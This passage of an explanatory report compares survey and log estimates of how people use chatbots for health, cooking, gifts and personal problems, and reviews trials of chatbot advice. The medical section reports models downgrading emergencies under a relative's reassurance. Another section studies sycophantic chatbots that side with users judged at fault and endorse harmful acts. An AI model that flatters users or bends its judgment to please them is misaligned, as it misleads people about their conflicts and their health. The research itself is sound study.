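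Interviews are better than posts at showing how a use fits into someone's day. PBS (2026) carried an Associated Press interview with Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old in Texas who takes weight-loss injections. When she has a question about a symptom, she tells ChatGPT how she is feeling instead of calling her doctor. "I use it for anything that I'm experiencing," she said. Her account shows that asking a chatbot medical questions can become routine. But reporters choose people with something to tell, so her case doesn't show how common this is.

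The Elon researchers avoided some of this problem by asking everyone in their companion group to describe their relationship with AI in their own words. People who see a chatbot as something like a calculator have little reason to write about it on a forum, but they will say so in a survey. The most common theme was that AI is just a tool. Others called it a confidant or a best friend, and one person had asked it how to communicate with a nine-year-old grandson.

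### What surveys miss

Small differences in wording can change the results a great deal. These are five estimates of how many American adults use AI for health. The Pew figure for late 2025 comes from DHInsights.

| Survey | Date | What people reported | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Late 2025 | Using chatbots as a source of health information | 22% |
| Gallup | October to December 2025 | Using an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
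| Pew | February 2026 | Using chatbots to get medical advice | 20% |
| KFF | February to March 2026 | Using AI for physical or mental health information or advice in the past year | 32% |
| Pew | June 2026 | Using chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

According to DHInsights, the two earliest surveys came before a wave of new AI health products in early 2026. But timing can't explain the gap between Pew's 20% and KFF's 32%, because KFF began its survey the day after Pew finished. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, since the margins of error were under two points for Pew and three for KFF. The most likely reason is that "medical advice" sounds more serious than "information or advice" about health. Someone who asks what their cholesterol reading means may not think of the answer as medical advice.

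Pew's figure rose from 20% to 34% in four months. Some people probably did take up the habit in that time, but the second survey also asked about eight specific purposes, which helps people remember things that a general question doesn't bring to mind.

People can misremember their chatbot use even when the survey question is clear. KFF asked about the past year, Elon about the past six months, and Pew about what people "ever" do. Someone who asked a chatbot about a rash last spring may have forgotten it, while someone who asked about one fourteen months ago may wrongly place it within the year. Frequent users also struggle to recall every subject they have raised, and everyday questions are the easiest to forget because they matter little. None of these surveys compared people's answers with their actual messages, which could measure how much they forget.

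People probably underreport using chatbots for emotional support because they are embarrassed. Becker's Behavioral Health's *1 in 5 youths, young adults seek mental health advice from AI* reports that in the JAMA Pediatrics study, 63.3% of the young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice had not told family, friends or anyone else they trusted. Many Americans also disapprove of this use. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 39% of adults think chatbots do more to hurt lonely people who use them for support, while 19% think they do more to help. The share who think they do more to hurt is 49% among adults under 30, who use chatbots for emotional support the most.

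But people who hide something from their parents may still report it in an anonymous survey, as the young people in that study did. Nearly everyone in Pew's February survey answered online, without an interviewer listening. Only 3% of non-users gave fear of being judged as a major reason for not using chatbots, so simply using one seems to carry little shame. Any undercount is more likely to affect particular subjects, such as sex, debt or suicidal thoughts.

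People also use AI without noticing it or without calling it a chatbot. Search engines now often place AI-written summaries above their results. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read these summaries, compared with 49% who use chatbots. Another 10% were not sure whether they read them. Gallup asked about any "AI tool or chatbot" and found that about 70% of adults had used one. Among people in that survey who had recently used AI for health, 55% had used AI built into a web search and 61% had used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

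This matters most for health and other subjects that people have long looked up online. KFF found that 68% of adults had used a search engine for health information or advice in the past year, about twice as many as had used AI. Many of them must have read an AI summary. Someone who searches for "swollen ankle" and acts on the AI summary at the top of the results may truthfully tell Pew that they never use a chatbot.

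## Health, cooking, gifts and personal problems: comparing the counts

Depending on the source, health makes up about 5%, 10% or 22% of what people ask ChatGPT, and a third of American adults say they use chatbots for it. These figures can all be roughly right because they measure different things. The counts for personal problems differ even more. There is only one good count for cooking and none for gifts.

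### Why the health figures differ

Researchers at Rutgers University got both health figures, 10.2% and 22%, from the same American panel. For the lower figure, a language model assigned each conversation one main subject. If a woman asks for help with an email to her boss and mentions that she needs time off for a knee operation, the model will probably label the conversation as work. For the higher figure, a classifier checked every conversation for health content and counted emotional support as health.

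Emotional support made up 20% of the health conversations on the wider count, or about 4.4% of all conversations, so it accounts for at most 4.4 points of the nearly 12-point gap between the two figures. Most of the rest probably comes from conversations like the one about the knee operation, where health comes up but isn't the main subject. Questions about a symptom or condition made up a quarter of the wider count, or about 5.5% of all conversations.

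OpenAI's two figures are lower, and they cover different things. Chatterji and colleagues put health, fitness, beauty and self-care at 5.7% of messages. OpenAI's January 2026 report on health care gave a share of more than 5%. According to Becker's Hospital Review, that report also covers questions about insurance plans, claims and bills. Chatterji and colleagues' category probably leaves out many of those, but it includes beauty questions, such as how to do one's eyebrows.

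The question about eyebrows is an example from the economists' classifier instructions, which a programmer known as cipherself (2025) reposted as *openai-classifier-prompts*. The instructions help to explain health's low share, because the classifier must choose which "capability" the user wants from a list that also includes translation and tutoring. A question about recent breakthroughs in cancer research counts as specific information rather than health. By the same logic, a request to translate a hospital letter should count as translation, and a complaint to a health insurer as writing.

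Microsoft's figures suggest that these rules could exclude more than a fifth of the health conversations on its Copilot chatbot. In *How people use Copilot for Health*, Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026) classed 11.6% of health conversations as research or academic support and 9.8% as medical paperwork. OpenAI's classifier would probably put most of these under tutoring, writing or facts.

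Emotional wellbeing made up only 3.9% of health conversations on Copilot, compared with 20% for emotional support in the Rutgers panel. Much of this gap may come from Costa-Gomes and her colleagues drawing their sample from conversations that a program had already labelled "Health and Fitness", while the Rutgers researchers ran their classifier on every conversation. The Copilot sample may therefore have missed conversations about, for example, a painful divorce.

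The share of conversations counted as being about health can depend heavily on the definition. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a program to group donated conversations, and its "health and wellness" group held 8.0% of them in India and 9.2% in Brazil. When the researchers combined all the groups with health-related names, the share of the same conversations rose by about a quarter in India, to 10.1%, and nearly doubled in Brazil, to 17.3%.

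The difference between messages and conversations probably matters less for the 5.7%, since the economists sampled only one message per conversation. The Rutgers panel is entirely American, which may matter more.

### How many people ask about health

Kikuchi and colleagues found that 34% of American adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. Pew Research Center (2026), in the detailed results of the same survey, reports that 51% used chatbots for any reason. About two thirds of chatbot users (34 ÷ 51) therefore use them for health, and half use them to work out what is causing symptoms.

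A topic can make up a small share of conversations even if many people ask about it. In Karnam and colleagues' sample of 300 donors, health made up 10.1% of conversations, but 45% of the donors named medical advice as one of their main uses of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's figures are consistent in the same way. The company says that one in four users asks about health care in a given week, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) confirms that this figure is worldwide. If 5% of the average user's 26 weekly messages are about health care, that is 1.3 messages per user. If only a quarter of users send them, they each send about five on average, which could all belong to one conversation.

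A quarter of users ask chatbots about health in a given week, 49% of the Rutgers panel did so in a year, and two thirds of American chatbot users have done so at some point. The share is larger over longer periods, though these figures cover different populations. But only 7% of American adults told Pew in October 2025 that they used chatbots often or extremely often for health information, and 59% said they never did, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers are skipping AI chatbots for health advice*.

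These figures also help to settle a conflict between two news reports. Becker's Hospital Review wrote that more than 40 million Americans ask ChatGPT about health care every day, while Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* gives the same number without limiting it to Americans. The 40 million are almost certainly people around the world. That would be about 5% of ChatGPT's 800 million users at the time, which is much more plausible than 40 million Americans. Forty million is about 15% of American adults, twice the share who told Pew that they often use any chatbot for health.

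The share of people who ask about a topic is more useful than the share of messages for assessing the fear that people will defer to chatbots. Someone who asks about chest pain once a year adds almost nothing to OpenAI's traffic, but that answer could matter more than a year of help with editing emails.

### Cooking and gifts

In Chatterji and colleagues' data, 0.9% of messages were about cooking and recipes, and 2.1% were about products. For the average user, that is about one message a month on cooking and a little over two on products. The cooking average could come from a quarter of users sending four messages a month, or from one user in thirty sending one every day. None of the major surveys covers recipes, so there is no way to tell how many users ask about cooking.

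The recipe count also leaves out many conversations about food. The classifier instructions label a request for a lasagna recipe as cooking and a question about how to start losing weight as health, so a dieter's meal plan could be counted as either. Meal plans, healthy eating and similar topics made up about 7% of the Copilot conversations that Microsoft counted as health. But OpenAI's cooking label also includes the question of whether turkey bacon is halal, which is partly religious.

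Requests for gift ideas have no label of their own. They most likely count as "creative ideas", a category that made up 3.9% of messages but also includes requests for coffee shop names and photography project themes.

Other messages about the same gift would be counted under different labels. A father's request for a good laptop under $1,000 for his daughter's birthday would probably count as a question about products, and a request for a note in her card would count as personal writing. Even if every gift request fell under creative ideas or products, the total would still be well below 6%, because both labels cover many other requests. Nobody has published a better estimate.

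*ChatGPT's Creative Side* (Pett, 2025) describes research by Jaeyeon Chung and Byung Cheol Lee on whether ChatGPT helps people solve everyday problems creatively, such as finding a present for a teenage niece. The research is about how creative the ideas are, so it doesn't show how often people ask for them.

The evidence on who asks about cooking is just as weak. Among the donors in Nigeria, women's conversations were more often about cooking and recipes than men's. But Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared many topics, so some differences were likely to appear by chance, and this one was not statistically significant after they corrected for this.

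The worldwide shares may also be a poor guide to any particular group. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, applied OpenAI's list of topics to 37,845 Australian conversations from the public WildChat collection. Translation was the most common topic, and most conversations were related to work, which they defined to include academic work. WildChat attracts unusual users, so these results don't describe Australians in general, but they show how much results from the same list of topics can vary between groups of users.

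Many people do use chatbots for recipes and presents, but such requests don't appear to dominate the records. By share of messages, tutoring is more than ten times as common as cooking.

### Personal problems: a small share of messages

Relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 paper. That is about 340 million of the 18 billion messages sent each week, or roughly one per user every two weeks. The total is approximate because the paper's sampling gave long conversations no extra weight. If personal conversations run longer than others, the true number is higher.

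It is tempting to work out from this how many people raise personal problems. Suppose that every message has the same chance *p* of being about one, whoever sends it and whatever came before. The chance that a message is about something else is then 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of a person's *n* messages are about something else is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The share of people who raise a personal problem at least once is therefore:

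share of people = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.019 and *n* = 26, the average number of messages per user per week, this gives 1 − 0.981²⁶, so about 39% of users would raise a personal problem in a given week, and almost all would over a year.

Surveys give a much lower figure. According to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 10% of American adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice. That is about 20% of chatbot users, since 49% of adults used chatbots at the time. The survey counted use at any time, not just in one week.

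### What could close the gap

The formula's assumptions are wrong, as the health figures show. If 5% of messages are about health care, the formula predicts that about 74% of users will ask about it in a week, but OpenAI counts only 25%. The formula would match that count if users sent between five and six independent messages a week instead of 26. With that number, it predicts that about 10% of users will ask about personal problems in a week, not 39%.

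One reason is that someone who describes a quarrel with a sister will probably send several messages about it in the same conversation. Karnam and colleagues found an average of six exchanges per conversation, so 26 messages would make just over four conversations. If each conversation keeps to one subject, the formula gives about 8% of users a week. Their donors were heavy users, and if ordinary users have shorter conversations, the figure will be somewhat higher.

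People also differ greatly in how much they use chatbots. Among the donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, the average was 162 conversations but the median was 60, because a few people had very many. Suppose one user sends 50 messages a week and another sends two. Their chances of raising a personal problem that week are about 62% and 4%, which average 33%. If each sent the average of 26 messages instead, the chance would be about 39% for both.

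These corrections deal with a single week, but they don't bring the figure for a longer period down to 20%. If a new, random 10% of users raised personal problems each week, more than a quarter would have done so within three weeks. Unless the survey figure is far too low, many of the same people must raise such problems repeatedly.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, found that emotional use was concentrated in a small group of users. In the JAMA Pediatrics survey, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 19.2% of young people had ever asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Only about 17% of that group did so at least weekly, or about 3% of all the young people surveyed.

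Personal problems can account for 1.9% of messages even if 20% of people write about them. If those people send as many ChatGPT messages overall as other users, 9.5% of their messages are about personal problems. That is two or three messages a week, or one six-message conversation every two to three weeks.

Either figure could still change a lot under a different definition. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied two definitions of a mental health conversation to the same 620,699 WildChat conversations. The narrow definition required a real person who explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, and 0.21% met it. The wide one required only that mental health come up, even in passing, and 4.90% met it, 23 times as many. The wide figure is probably somewhat too high, because in a check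 against human reviewers, a third of the conversations the classifier flagged were not about mental health.

OpenAI's label is both wider and narrower than what Pew asked about. It includes a user who is happy about a promotion, who probably wouldn't call that emotional support. But it leaves out tips for reducing stress and a request for an AI girlfriend, which counts as role-play.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses yet another definition. It counts conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, and excludes requests for facts or general opinions. It includes only one conversation per user, so that heavy users could not dominate the count. About 6% of some 639,000 conversations qualified, but only 12% of those were about relationships, or 0.7% of the total. More than half were about health or careers. Describing the 6% as conversations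 about personal problems would be misleading without explaining that it includes questions such as whether to accept a job.

OpenAI's 1.9% is also a worldwide figure, while Pew surveyed only Americans. Self-reflection and emotional conversations made up 5.5% of the donated conversations in Brazil but were not among the 15 largest groups in India, Nigeria or Pakistan. The share of such messages in America could therefore be well above or below the world average.

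Finally, some people who ask chatbots for emotional support probably don't admit it in surveys. If only half of them admitted it, and the true share of users was 40%, each would need to send just over one such message a week to account for OpenAI's figure of 1.9% of messages.

### Which comparisons are sound

This table lists the main figures and what each one counts. The percentages of chatbot users are Pew's shares of all adults divided by the share of adults who use chatbots.

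| Subject | Source | Unit counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | Chatterji and colleagues | Messages worldwide | 5.7% |
| Health as the main subject | Rutgers University | US conversations | 10.2% |
| Health, including emotional support | Rutgers University | US conversations | 22% |
| Health care | Becker's Hospital Review | ChatGPT users worldwide, in a week | 25% |
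| Health as a main or secondary subject | Rutgers University | US panel members, in a year | 49% |
| Any of eight health reasons | Kikuchi and colleagues | US chatbot users, ever | 67% |
| Cooking and recipes | Chatterji and colleagues | Messages worldwide | 0.9% |
| Products | Chatterji and colleagues | Messages worldwide | 2.1% |
| Gifts | None | None | No figure |
| Relationships and personal reflection | Chatterji and colleagues | Messages worldwide | 1.9% |
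| Guidance on relationships | Anthropic | Claude conversations, one per user | 0.7% |
| Mental health, narrow or wide definition | McBain and colleagues | WildChat conversations | 0.21% or 4.90% |
| Emotional support or advice | Pew Research Center | US chatbot users, ever | 20% |

The safest comparisons are between subjects in the same study. The four figures from Chatterji and colleagues come from one classifier and one set of messages, so they can be compared directly. Health drew three times as many messages as relationships and personal reflection, and about six times as many as cooking. In Pew's February 2026 survey, which asked the same adults about both uses, twice as many reported using chatbots for medical advice (20%) as for emotional support (10%).

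The Rutgers panel and Karnam and colleagues both found health shares of about 10%. These figures are also reasonably comparable, since both studies counted conversations by main subject. However, Karnam and colleagues counted mental health separately, at 5.7%, so part of the agreement may be coincidence.

The 1.9% figure is a share of messages and the 20% figure is a share of users, so the gap between them does not show that people exaggerate in surveys or that OpenAI hides emotional use. The difference between OpenAI's 5.7% in 2025 and the Rutgers panel's 22% in 2026 also does not show that health questions have quadrupled.

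The order of the subjects is more reliable than the exact share for any one of them. Health ranks ahead of personal problems in OpenAI's messages, the donated histories of Karnam and colleagues, Anthropic's guidance conversations and Pew's survey. Only Zao-Sanders's ranking of online posts differs, with therapy and companionship first and medical advice twelfth.

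## Whether everyday advice from chatbots helps

Usage counts don't show whether a chatbot's advice helps people. Randomised experiments are better evidence because they assign people to different kinds of help by chance, so later differences between the groups probably come from the help. In the main experiments, people readily followed chatbots' personal advice but felt no better afterwards than people who had chatted about hobbies instead. Chatbots did not improve people's choices in medical scenarios, and flattering replies made people less willing to make up after a quarrel. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and newer models may do better.

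### Advice on health, careers and relationships

The largest trial of personal advice comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people to match the UK population. Each person chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss it with GPT-4o for 20 minutes or to talk to GPT-4o about their hobbies. The eight versions of the adviser differed in how cautious and concrete they were and whether they had the person's details. About 95% of participants reported back two to three weeks later on what they had done.

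Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. GPT-4o also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. Giving the chatbot personal details raised the figure for personal problems only slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. People followed advice with serious consequences about as often as trivial advice, and even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% followed the advice.

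These figures are weak evidence for Kissinger's fear that people would obey chatbots. Participants reported their own behavior, and some may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted to hear that. The advice was also mostly harmless. A filter checked every reply and replaced dangerous ones, which would otherwise have reached only 22 of the 2,302 participants. The trial therefore can't show what people do with bad advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues that suggests people don't accept everything, since they rarely adopted a chatbot's moral advice when it came with poor reasons.

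Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower on average than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the gap had shrunk to 0.02, which could easily be due to chance. Scores of this kind usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so both differences are small. Between 6% and 8% of each group developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, with no clear difference between groups.

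People who followed the advice felt better than those who ignored it, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps acting on any suggestion is good for people, or perhaps those with the energy to act were already starting to feel better.

The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it doesn't show whether the advice was better than no advice or a friend's advice. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) comes closer, comparing three five-minute chatbot conversations with writing journal entries alone. The conversations improved participants' mood in the moment. But in a month-long experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people who discussed emotional matters with AI ended with worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, though the difference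 of 0.06 standard deviations was too small for most people to notice.

### Medical scenarios

Well-being is a vague measure of advice, which can be useful without making anyone happier. Medical questions have clearer right answers. In a trial led by the University of Oxford and published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave nearly 1,300 people in Britain written scenarios describing symptoms and a medical history. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), the cases included a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to say what the condition might be and what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

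The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either a chatbot or whatever they would normally use, usually a search engine. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. When the researchers entered the full scenarios themselves, the models named the right condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models named it less than 35% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. People who used search engines named it more than 40% of the time. Chatbot users chose the right course of action about 44% of the time, and Oxford reports that their decisions were no better than the comparison group's.

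Several things can go wrong between a model that knows the answer and a person who needs it.

The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), which reprints a New York Times article, describes a study in which about half of the mistakes seemed to come from users leaving out information. One participant told the chatbot about severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and it suggested indigestion. The participant had not mentioned where the pain was or how often it came, details that would have pointed to gallstones.

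The model may also misjudge the information it receives. Two participants had the same scenario, a brain hemorrhage. One described a "terrible headache" with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and GPT-4o recommended rest in a dark room. The other had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o told them to get emergency care. The difference had some basis, since the second reply treated the sudden onset as a warning sign, but a doctor who heard the first description would have asked how the headache began.

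Finally, the person has to use the reply. Chatbots often mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and participants struggled to tell them apart. Some ignored a correct diagnosis from the chatbot.

These failures compound. In a hypothetical example, 70% of users give the chatbot the details it needs, it then names the right condition 95% of the time, and half of the users who see that condition choose it. If all the other users fail, only about 33% get the right answer (0.70 × 0.95 × 0.50), even though the chatbot is nearly always right when it has the details.

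This explains the wrong diagnoses better than the wrong decisions. Given the full scenario, the models recommended the right action just over 56% of the time, so even a user who passed on every detail and took the advice would have made the wrong choice more than four times in ten. For someone at home, knowing how soon to get help usually matters more than knowing the name of the condition.

The participants were not ill, which could have affected the results either way. Real patients can answer questions that the written scenario doesn't cover, and they have more reason to read the reply carefully. But they often don't know which symptoms are important, while the participants had those symptoms written down for them.

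### Whether newer models do better

GPT-4o was among the best models when the Oxford team ran the trial in late 2024, but OpenAI has since retired it from ChatGPT. The company told The New York Times that its newer models make far fewer errors on health questions and are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Follow-up questions should help with missing details if they come early enough.

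Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) give an example of a chatbot asking questions too late in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. In July 2026 they told ChatGPT, then running on GPT-5.5, that they were throwing up and that it was "maybe food poisoning". The reply recommended sips of water, then toast and bananas, and listed warning signs. Only at the end did it ask about age, other symptoms and major medical conditions. A person with diabetes who has skipped an insulin injection could be dangerously ill, but might stop reading after the food advice and never reach those questions.

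The researchers then tested three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four such cases, each opening with a vague message and becoming more alarming. In 9 of the 12 combinations of model and case, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Many of these replies also asked questions. When a patient proposed something risky, such as sleeping it off, the models objected 8 times out of 9.

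A short instruction to ask questions before giving advice stopped the early advice in all 12 combinations. But the models' questions still weren't good enough. Only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply. Hua and colleagues ran each test once and used scripts or simulated patients, so the results show how these models can behave, but not how often they mislead people.

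OpenAI launched a health feature, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined how well the feature judged the urgency of cases that doctors wrote. ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were, typically advising a medical visit within a day or two instead of a trip to the emergency department. In borderline cases, it was much more likely to change its recommendation, mostly toward less urgent care, when the description included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms.

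But the test used an exam format, in which ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four letters and could not ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a reply to the test, reports that more natural conversations raised models' accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and that the models recognised the diabetic emergency every time. The exam format therefore explains some of the failures, though the reply cautions against concluding that natural conversation solves the problem.

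None of these newer tests repeats the Oxford comparison, in which ordinary people used either a chatbot or their usual methods. Current models probably lose less information in conversation, because they ask more questions. How much this improves people's decisions is still unknown.

### A trial with hospital patients

The best evidence from real patients comes from a public hospital in Sichuan, China. In June 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues randomly offered some patients there a medical chatbot when they booked an appointment online, usually about a day before the visit (*Directional AI Advice*, 2026). The main comparison covers 11,666 completed visits to doctors who saw both patients who were offered the chatbot and patients who weren't.

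| Outcome of the visit | Without the offer | Change with the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 points |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points |

Patients used the chatbot before only 17% of the visits for which it was available. If the offer affected only the people who used it, the effect on them was about six times the average effect, or a drop of 27 points for prescriptions (4.6 ÷ 0.17) and a rise of 16 points for tests. These users were younger and more often employed than average, so other patients might respond differently.

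The changes matched the advice. When the chatbot mentioned a diagnostic test, it recommended the test without reservation 94.5% of the time, compared with 7.8% for antibiotics and 3.8% for traditional Chinese medicine. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of lawsuits, since a company could be liable for a harmful drug but not for an unnecessary test. That is plausible but probably not the only reason, because doctors and health agencies also warn against taking antibiotics too readily.

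It is hard to say whether patients benefited. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe, so fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, but some patients may have missed drugs they needed. Total spending didn't change. Patients who received the offer were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but this difference could be due to chance, or might only mean that they went elsewhere.

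Patients who had been offered the chatbot were less satisfied with their visit and less inclined to do what the doctor told them, but the doctors found them easier to talk to and clearer about their symptoms. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and those offered the chatbot were less likely to answer, so the drop in satisfaction is less certain than the changes in the medical records.

In this trial, the chatbot seems to have made patients a little less likely to do what their doctors told them, which counts against the idea that people simply obey chatbots. The trial is also unusual because it recorded what people did. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of earlier research, found that studies of how people respond to chatbots' advice on symptoms mostly asked what they intended to do.

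### Disputes with other people

Someone who tells a chatbot about a quarrel gives only one side of it. If a man says that his sister overreacted when he missed her birthday, the chatbot can't get her account. A sensible friend might point out how she probably felt, but a sycophantic chatbot agrees with him, so he feels more certain that he was right and sees less reason to apologise.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often chatbots are sycophantic and how this affects people. They first gave 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum to 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In each post, someone described a dispute and asked whether they were in the wrong, and the forum had voted that they were. On average, the models told the poster they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

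Reddit's voters can be wrong, and they too had heard only one side. But the models also supported some plainly bad behavior. Given 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as deception, they endorsed the act in 47% of the replies that took a clear position. The typical model took a clear position on only 1,432 of the statements, so it endorsed the act in roughly one in ten of them overall.

The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about an imagined dispute and a chatbot's reply to it. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of conversation. In both, the researchers randomly assigned participants either a sycophantic chatbot or one that was willing to disagree. Participants then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing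 their behavior. The table compares results for the sycophantic chatbot with those for the other one.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own disputes, perhaps because they already had firm views about them. The second column is the better guide to everyday use. Half a point on a seven-point scale is a small effect, but it came from a single conversation.

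The sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider that person's point of view. This may be part of the explanation, since it would give users less reason to apologise even if the chatbot never told them outright that they were right.

The experiments compared two kinds of chatbot, so they don't show that asking a chatbot is worse than asking nobody, or than asking a friend who always takes your side. They also measured intentions right after the conversation, and some people who felt sure of themselves then may have apologised later.

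People rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies about 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, so this gives them an incentive to make chatbots sycophantic. People's preference for flattery is also a reason to be careful with surveys in which they call chatbots' advice helpful, since they may rate advice highly because it flatters them. In the UK trial, people were more likely to follow advice from a chatbot that flattered them, although this link appeared only in an exploratory analysis and sycophancy as a whole made no clear difference.

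The findings appeared in *Science* in March 2026, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), but the models date from 2025 or earlier. Companies can make a chatbot less sycophantic, as the researchers did for their experiments, though users may like it less. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked chatbots' advice on well-being above the most popular replies on Reddit. They also preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

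### What people would accept to give chatbots up

Advice is only part of what people get from chatbots, and economists have tried to estimate the total value in dollars. They use consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to a person and what they pay for it. Someone who values ChatGPT at $30 a month and uses the free version has a surplus of $30 a month. Sales figures don't reflect this value, because most people pay nothing.

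Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for money. Each person was offered one amount, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who refused an amount shows how many users value a month of access at more than that. The researchers fitted a curve to these shares to estimate the average monthly value, then multiplied it by the number of users and by 12 to get a total for the year.

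| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Middle (median) value per month | about $3 | about $11 |
| US users aged 18 to 64 | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The total value to users reached $183 billion in July 2026, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*. The increase since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly. An earlier estimate for 2024 was $97 billion, far more than the roughly $7 billion the main companies earned from these tools in the United States that year, according to Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).

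Users differ widely in how much they value AI tools, so the gap between the average and the median is more informative than the total. The median user in March 2026 would have given up every AI tool for a month for about $11, while 12% of users refused even $500. If the calculation counts each of those who refused at $500, they contribute $60 to the average (0.12 × $500), or nearly half of it. Collis's slides for a talk at Ivey Business School show the same pattern in earlier data, in which 44% of users would have given up the tools for $1 and 12% would not have done so for $400.

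The total could be too low, because some of those who refused $500 would presumably have wanted far more. It could also be too high, because people may answer differently when the money isn't real, as the researchers acknowledge, and because people generally demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

The estimate also covers much more than everyday advice. Nearly half of the people in the 2026 survey used AI for work, and they valued it more than others did. People who used it for practical guidance or to find information also valued it more, but the survey doesn't separate the value of everyday advice from the value of help with work.

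Consumer surplus measures what people think they would lose without chatbots. They may overvalue medical answers they can't check, or a chatbot they like because it agrees with them.

### Time saved at home

A chatbot could help even if its answers are no better than a search engine's, as long as it gives them faster. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) looked for such time savings in the browsing records of more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. They sorted websites into leisure and "productive" uses, such as education, job searches and research. Households that started using ChatGPT spent more time on leisure sites, while their time on productive ones, including time in ChatGPT, stayed about the same.

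The researchers compared households by their online habits in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, because comparing users with non-users would be misleading. A student who has just finished her exams, for example, may both try ChatGPT and watch more videos. Households that had spent much of their time on sites a chatbot could partly replace were more likely to take up ChatGPT later. If these earlier habits affected later leisure only through ChatGPT, the difference in leisure between these households and others can be attributed to ChatGPT.

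That is a big assumption, and the method magnifies any error in it. A typical difference in earlier habits (one standard deviation) raised the share of households that had tried ChatGPT by only 2.5 percentage points, so the calculation scales up differences between households by a factor of about 40. The resulting estimate is that ChatGPT raised leisure browsing about four and a half times, which is hard to believe for a chatbot that most people use a few times a day. On these figures, the underlying difference in leisure browsing would be only about 4%, and some other change in online habits could have caused it.

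The headline estimate, that ChatGPT made productive tasks at home 76% to 176% more efficient, is more uncertain still. Blank and colleagues inferred it from an economic model of how people divide their time, because they couldn't see whether people got more done. The data also leave out offline activity and phones, on which many people ask their everyday questions. A parent who gets a week's meal plan from ChatGPT in a minute has surely saved some time, but this study can't show how much.

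### Lawsuits and single cases

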